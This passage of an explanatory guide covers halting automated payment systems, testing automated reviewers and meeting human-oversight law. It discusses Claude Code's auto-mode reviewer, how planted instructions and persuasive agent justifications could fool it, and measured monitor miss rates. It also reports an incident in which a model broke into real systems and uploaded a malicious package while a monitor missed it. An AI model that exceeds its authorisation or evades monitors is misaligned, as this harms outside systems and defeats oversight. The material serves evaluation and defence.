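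The processor also has to decide how easily the halt should trigger. Suppose software counts payments with a wrong amount each minute. At 200 payments a second and a normal error rate of 0.1%, the average is 12 a minute. A control chart with the usual limits would give an alarm at 23. That may be a reasonable point for someone to start investigating, but chance alone would produce about four such minutes a day, which is too many for an automatic halt.

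If the error rate rose to 1%, the software would count about 120 wrong amounts a minute. The processor could set the halt at 50 and still stop the fault in the first minute. Random variation would practically never reach that limit if errors were independent. Real errors often come in clusters, such as when one merchant sends a bad file, so the processor should test the limit on past records before relying on it. A rise too small to trigger the halt would need a slower check, but it would do less damage each minute.

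Suddenly halting a trading system can itself cause harm, because the firm may be left with half-finished trades. The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly conditions. A payment processor has a similar problem if it halts after taking a customer's money but before paying the merchant, so it has to decide in advance whether to complete or return such payments.

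### Who may lift a halt

People can switch off an automatic halt. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned provisional options orders into real ones, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), the bank sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to exchanges in less than an hour. It had automatic blocks that cut off outgoing messages when they came too fast, but an employee lifted several. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that the staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the bank's policy on them.

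The employee may well have thought the blocks were needlessly holding up ordinary business. A false halt and a real one can look the same on a single screen, so a firm should require staff to identify the cause of a halt before lifting it. Under the European Commission regulation, if a firm's pre-trade controls block an order, the firm may release it only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff record their reason for releasing an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

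Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. Wrongly halting one software version for five minutes usually causes a modest loss that is easy to estimate, but wrongly restarting it may repeat the original loss. The processor could let anyone on the monitoring team stop a payment stream, but require two people to restart it, including one from outside the team that runs it. They could then restart with a small share of payments, as in a staged release.

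Firms also need to control changes to the limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock after its price moved by 5%. It raised that threshold to 15% early in the Covid pandemic, when prices were moving sharply, and did not review it until after the May 2022 incident, more than two years later. The FCA says a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the erroneous orders. Temporary increases should expire automatically, so that someone has to justify keeping them. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup's derivatives traders had made about 985 changes to another limit on value between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

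A limit can also stop working by accident. In 2021 Citigroup's staff asked for a check to be removed because it duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug also switched off the control on duplicate orders. That May the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock, more than a million in all. Its monitoring teams received no alert because the alerts came from the control that was off, and the exchange noticed the problem instead. The only way to be sure that a limit works is to test it, for example by sending an absurdly large order through a copy of the whole system. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, which would not reveal a gap between them.

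### When a firm can take transactions back

Goldman avoided most of its potential loss because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* puts the potential loss at $500 million and the final loss at about $38 million. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires European trading venues to be able to cancel transactions after certain malfunctions.

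Reversal is a poor substitute for a limit, because it depends on someone else's decision and on the money still being there. A processor that pays a merchant twice can usually deduct the extra from the next payout, but if it pays a criminal who empties the account within minutes, there may be nothing left to recover. Reversal also moves the cost to people who relied on the transaction, such as an investor who bought an option at $1 and then sold something else to pay for it.

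## Use automated reviewers and test them

An automated reviewer can compare each of an agent's actions with what someone asked the agent to do, so it can catch mistakes that stay within every fixed limit. Anthropic has published the design, error rates and some failures of the reviewer in Claude Code.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, gives a fixed order of checks:

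1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do most edits to files in the project folder.
3. The second model checks everything else, such as commands that delete shared files or send data elsewhere.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

Auto mode ignores any user's rule that allows almost every command, since it would let the riskiest commands skip the third step.

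Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes two stages in that step. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few wait for the slower stage.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the code. Auto mode is designed to block that command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine and the deletion would be hard to undo.

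After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks a person to decide. In March, Claude Code ended the session at that point if there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. This lets an overnight job continue, but it also gives the agent more chances to find an action that the reviewer wrongly allows.

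### Why it ignores the agent's explanation

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's comments because they might include a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of commands because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed more overreaching actions when it could also read the comments and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

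A later investigation by Anthropic gives an example of the danger. During security tests built by an outside partner, a misconfiguration left the partner's test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while its reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. A monitor that read this reasoning also treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the incident. Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked only two of the three incidents that Anthropic tested it on, though three cases are too few to give an error rate.

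Removing this material can hide information the reviewer needs. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The hypothetical processor could avoid some of this problem by giving its reviewer the supplier's bank details from the processor's own records, but not the agent's note about why the details had changed.

### What the published results support

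The March tests used three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage clears most of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears some actions the filter correctly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

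The 0.4% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because the sample of ordinary actions was large. The 17% figure is about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

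A 17% miss rate matters more when an agent can try again. If the reviewer's errors were independent, an agent that attempted three overreaching actions would get at least one through 43% of the time. In practice, similar attempts would probably get similar verdicts, so the risk would grow more slowly.

In August, Anthropic reported the results of a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. These rates are not comparable with March's 17%, because the two tests used different actions.

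The 7% also includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the fixes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had originally missed 12% of these attacks too, it would now miss about 8%. So the improvement seems to extend to new attacks, although Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) doesn't give the sample sizes needed to calculate a margin of error.

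Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. In 2.4% of automated sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The company's safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 3,000 automated ones and 1,000 manual ones. At those rates, the flagged sessions would include 72 harmful automated ones and 63 harmful manual ones, so the automated mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

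Users also chose their own mode, and may have approved actions manually when the work was riskier. A model graded the harm, so its mistakes affect the comparison too. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but to measure how much safer, a firm would have to randomly assign similar tasks to each mode and count the harm in all of them.

In another test, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode's protections off, so this result is stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer. The 720 attempts also consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, which makes them weaker evidence than 720 different attacks.

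### Forty thousand wrongful blocks a day

At the processor, a 0.4% false positive rate on 10 million payments a day would mean about 40,000 wrongly blocked payments. That is nearly as many as the 49,950 good payments its fraud model already flags, and checking the blocked payments by hand would take about 556 more reviewers.

A coding agent usually has to retry only once after a wrongful block, but the processor may lose a customer. At $20 each, 40,000 wrongful blocks a day would cost $800,000. If the reviewer caught 83% of the 1,000 frauds the fraud model misses, it would save only $166,000. To break even, it could wrongly block at most about 0.08% of good payments.

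The same error rate would be manageable for the agents that handle disputes. They take 30,000 actions a day, so 0.4% would be about 120 wrongful blocks. Two people could review all of those at five minutes each, whereas approving every action by hand would take 42 people. These rates come from coding, so the processor would have to measure its own.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

If one automated reviewer misses 10% of bad transactions, adding another that also misses 10% might seem to leave only 1%. That is true only if their errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for how often both are wrong:

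p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and, when the miss rates are equal, 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same transactions. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%:

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
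|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A low correlation between reviewers' errors doesn't help much if the added reviewer is inaccurate. In the study where automated review caught 89% of planted commands, the correlation between its errors and the human testers' was only about 0.09, but the testers added almost nothing because they missed most commands of any kind.

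### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have found that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement among models that answered a legal question wrongly. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%.

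A reviewer that can only allow or block has just one way to be wrong about a bad transaction. For such reviewers, the useful measure is how often they fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The number of independent votes that *n* models are worth is approximately

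n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of those items may have been hard or ambiguous, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found similar clusters of errors and cautions that differences in difficulty can produce them. At a payment firm, a fraud that both reviewers miss goes through, whether they missed it because they were trained alike or because it was hard to spot.

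Buying the second model from another company, a common remedy, may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm would learn much more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who made each model.

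Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models by how differently they construct their responses, estimating the difference by compressing the text. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but most of the shared errors remain.

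A panel of automated reviewers can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions at Amazon. The combinations' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, but the majority vote was more accurate than any single combination. Experts decided the 1,416 cases where the panel disagreed with the original label. They also checked 400 of the cases where it agreed and found 12 errors.

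Nobody would have found those 12 without that second check. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be with two conventional classifiers that rated network security alerts. Both classifiers were wrong on the same 13.4% of alerts, compared with the 3.8% that independent errors would produce. When the two disagreed, the system used the more severe rating. The classifiers had agreed on 90.6% of the alerts that the system still rated too low. Human reviewers would never have seen those alerts if a firm had sent them only the disagreements.

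### Should AI oversee AI?

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that people can't supervise systems that make millions of decisions, so other AI systems should. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, an AI governance company, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Under his proposal, people would still set the rules and thresholds, decide when the system must stop or call a person, and answer for failures. The monitoring AI would be independent of the AI it monitors.

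The argument about speed is sound, for the same reasons that people could not review instant payments by hand. Independence is harder to achieve than Kazim suggests. Claude Code's reviewer is separate from the agent, with its own instructions and a restricted view, but it comes from the same company and sometimes runs on the same model. Even a reviewer from another company may make many of the same errors as the agent.

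Kazim also says that no serious technology leader regards a weekly review or a sampled audit as real oversight of such fast systems. An audit can't stop a bad action in time, but without one a firm wouldn't know whether its automated reviewer misses 1% of bad actions or 30%. Adding a third model to check the second would raise the same question about the third, so the firm eventually needs evidence from outside the models, such as a customer who confirms a fraud.

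People also have to choose the rules. Anthropic writes the defaults, and *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can change them and list the systems it trusts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the limits that some of Anthropic's customers have set. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so their accounts are poor evidence of how well auto mode works, but they do show that even enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves.

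A good automated reviewer can also fail if people mishandle its warnings. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty tasks in its models' training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A firm should therefore have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings.

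### A testing routine

The processor could test an automated reviewer of its dispute agents as follows:

1. Write down what the reviewer must block, and the highest miss rate and false positive rate the processor will accept, before anyone sees a result.
2. Collect real mistakes, planted mistakes and ordinary actions. About 400 bad actions would measure a 10% miss rate to within three percentage points. Keep some of them from the people who build the reviewer.
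3. Run the reviewer on live work without letting it block anything. Have people check what it would have blocked and a random sample of what it would have allowed.
4. Run the existing checks on the same bad actions and count how many every check misses. Keep the new reviewer only if the extra errors it catches are worth more than its running costs and wrongful blocks.
5. Pay outsiders to attack it, fix the weaknesses they find, and test it again on attacks that its developers have not seen.
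6. Switch the reviewer off during a test to see what happens. Claude Code refuses an action if its reviewer gives no verdict. The processor should also decide whether an agent may continue after repeated blocks when nobody is available to ask.
7. Once the reviewer is in use, keep planting errors and checking a random sample of the actions it allows, including those that every check approved.
8. Repeat the tests whenever the model, its rules or the information it receives changes. Claude Code's reviewer has changed models since March, so the March error rates may no longer apply.

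The processor can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models a statement and its opposite, such as "this refund matches the customer's claim" and "this refund does not match the customer's claim". If two reviewers each accept both statements, both must have accepted the same false statement. The test can't detect cases where both reviewers accept the false statement and reject the true one, so the processor would still need people to check a sample.

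## Make human involvement meet the law

Some data protection, AI and insurance rules require a person to be involved in decisions, and an automated reviewer does not meet that requirement even if it passes every test. Courts and regulators increasingly examine what the person actually did. In practice, they ask whether the reviewer had the relevant information, time to consider it, the competence to understand it and the power to change the result.

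### Why a token reviewer does not satisfy Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this as a ban in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), one that applies even if the person never invokes it. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

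Adding a person takes a decision outside the ban only if that person's involvement is meaningful and "not a token review", according to the 2017 EU guidelines quoted in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

Refusing a $60 card purchase would rarely be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, since the customer can usually pay another way. Freezing the customer's account might well be. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but the firm still needs such a law, with safeguards, or one of the other two exceptions.

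### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the decisions.

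The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision by producing a credit score if its client "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

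The CJEU did not say how often a client must follow a score before the client "draws strongly" on it, but its reasoning could apply to a payment processor that sells fraud scores to merchants. If the merchants refuse nearly every customer with a high score, the processor may be making automated decisions even though an employee at each merchant enters the final decision.

Rijo reports that the CJEU later ruled, in February 2025, that a firm must explain to the customer the procedure and principles it actually applied. A firm that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

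Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four further SCHUFA cases in October 2026. It partly set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back for rehearing, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026). *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains that if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, courts will now presume that the score caused it, so customers no longer need to prove what happened inside the bank. But customers can demand details of the calculation only once a score has actually harmed them, and Hubrig objects that this turns a right to information into a means of limiting damage afterwards. Lenders whose staff really do decide independently therefore have a good reason to keep evidence of it.

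### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, describes suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning.

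Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also disputes that any permanent deactivations were automated. The appeal could change the outcome, but for now a firm should not assume that a decision falls outside Article 22 because it is temporary or aims to stop fraud.

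In 2023 Uber lost a case in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal over drivers it had dismissed. The company pointed to its human reviewers, but the court found on the facts that their reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has relaxed its version of the ban. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed firms to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply when the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

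ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says the reviewer should assess the decision while their review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They also need training in the system's logic and limits, and must consider the data and factors behind the decision. They should meet all these requirements for every decision they make about a person.

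Under this test, several useful forms of oversight do not count:

- **Audit samples:** The ICO says that spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement.
- **Steering:** People who design a system do so long before it decides about anyone, so their work does not count as involvement in a particular decision.
- **Correction afterwards:** The person must act before the firm applies the decision. A monitor who unfreezes an account the next day may be providing a safeguard, but the freeze was still automated.

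The ICO also distinguishes a system that makes a judgment from one that only applies a rule that a person set. If a business decides in advance which types of payment card to accept, its software does not make a separate decision each time it rejects one. By the same reasoning, a block on all payments above $10,000 may fall outside the rules, but a refusal based on a score of the customer's behaviour would be covered.

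The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. When similar decisions affect people differently, it advises a firm to apply the safeguards to all of them unless the firm can reliably identify who will be seriously affected. A payment processor can rarely do that because it does not know which refused payments were for rent.

For the invented processor, reviewing the 1,000 or so appeals a day estimated earlier would take 42 reviewers at 15 minutes per appeal, compared with 819 to review every alert. Some criminals would appeal too, so the processor would need more than 42.

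These details may change. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the final guidance "forthcoming". *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" among firms.

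### Does the AI Act require approval of every output?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A person does not generally have to approve each output, but the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where a firm uses it.

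The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them.

Article 14 requires human confirmation in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face in a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers would have had little need for this rule if Article 14 already required a person to confirm every output.

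Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance group Marsh McLennan argue in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that involving a person may make some systems worse. They suggest doing so where AI makes decisions with financial, legal or health consequences, but not where it only helps someone find a form. Article 14 leaves room for such choices. The drawback, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), is that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the responsible person should be.

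Firms have more time than they expected to meet the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Neither delay affects Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

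The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 is therefore unlikely to cover the processor's fraud model, although Article 22 still might. If the processor reused the model's score to decide who could pay in instalments, the exclusion would probably no longer apply, because the processor would then be using the score to assess creditworthiness.

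### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that the health insurer Cigna used to review claims. The system compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they signed denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

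Doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, an average of 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 100 doctors doing nothing else for two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple way of matching codes, involved no AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That is a fair answer to the charge that Cigna stopped people from getting treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

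Where the law or an insurance policy promises an individual medical judgment, it is not enough for doctors to approve a list of acceptable matches. A stronger defence would be that doctors made the real decision when they drew up the list, and reading 50 patients' files may add little if a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis. But a diagnosis code leaves out much of a patient's file, such as symptoms that justified the test. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody considered the patient's circumstances, although it can't show whether a particular denial was wrong.

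A class action filed in California in July 2023 alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of insurance claims without the individual examination that state law requires. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, while allowing them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that their treatment was denied through its PxDx system.

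The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Under their proposal, arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action would finish in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate may be a long way off.

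### State laws that require a clinician's decision

Some US states have since tightened their rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The rule covers reviews before and after treatment.

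Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, targets batch approval more directly. Before an insurer refuses a claim or an advance request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still employ a doctor who glances at each file and agrees with the software. However, both laws allow a regulator to investigate the doctor's conduct. They generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which are governed by federal law. Those plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

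### Do oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and override them in ways that make decisions worse. Green also argues that policies based on the assumption that oversight works make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since the agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

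Measured catch rates give the first step good support. The second depends on how a rule is written and enforced. At Cigna, a requirement for individual review gave patients a legal basis to challenge PxDx once reporters had discovered how long the doctors spent reviewing, and did not protect the system from criticism. A rule that requires only a person's signature is much closer to what Green fears.

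Green would keep people involved, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. A private processor could adopt the first part by testing its reviewers before launch and delaying the system if they failed.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it.

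A 2018 crash in Arizona fits much of this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was clearly at fault, but the design was too, because it depended on someone staying alert for hours while the car drove itself.

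A doctor who signs thousands of denials a month could end up in a similar position. The doctor's name is on every decision, but the company chose the matching list, the batch size and the workload.

The best reply to both critics is that a named human decision-maker protects a person's right to be heard. A driver suspended for taking a detour may know that the road was closed, and a patient may have a symptom that no code on the claim describes. Their right to explain means little unless someone can understand the explanation and change the result. This reply holds even if people catch no more errors than software does, because a person wrongly judged by a system that is right 99% of the time is still owed an answer.

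However, this is a much stronger reason to provide a competent person when someone contests a decision than to have a person approve every decision in advance. A firm that treats them the same may use up its reviewers' time on routine approvals and leave too little for the people who have something to explain. To avoid creating a crumple zone, the firm should also hold reviewers responsible for how they handle cases, and the managers who set targets and workloads responsible for the system.

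### Records that would convince an auditor

The GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and the ICO tells them to record how a person was involved in each decision. A written policy and a column of approvals would not have distinguished Cigna's process from careful review. An auditor needs records made at the time:

| What the auditor checks | Record to keep | Sign of a token review |
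|---|---|---|
| Information | What the reviewer could see and which files they opened, including any explanation from the customer | Verdicts on files that nobody opened |
| Time | When each review began and ended, and how many cases each reviewer had that day | Fifty verdicts in ten seconds |
| Competence | Training, qualifications and results on planted errors | Reviewers who can't explain what the score measures |
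| Power | Written authority to overrule the system, and what happened after each reversal | Managers who routinely undo reversals or penalise reviewers for them |
| Timing | When the reviewer decided and when the decision took effect | Refusals that took effect before the review |

The firm should keep each reviewer's reasons in the reviewer's own words, at least for refusals and reversals. If hundreds of reasons are identical, someone has probably pasted them. The firm should also keep old versions of the instructions, thresholds and review screen, because without them an auditor can't tell what a reviewer could see or do a year earlier.

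No single record shows conclusively whether a reviewer is exercising judgment. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so a firm that required five minutes per case would soon have timestamps that met the requirement whether or not anyone read the files. A low reversal rate may mean that the system is usually right. Planted errors help settle the question, because a reviewer who approves nearly all of them is not exercising judgment, regardless of the time recorded for each case.

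The auditor should also choose the cases. At U.S. Bank, the most important records were notes and test results showing what staff had left unread, and the bank had little reason to volunteer them. An auditor could draw 60 decisions at random, reconstruct each from the logs, and ask some of the reviewers to explain what they did. If all 60 reviews prove genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 5% of the firm's reviews were token reviews. If the auditor finds even a few token reviews, the firm should look for others by the same reviewers or from the same busy shifts, and offer the people affected a new decision.
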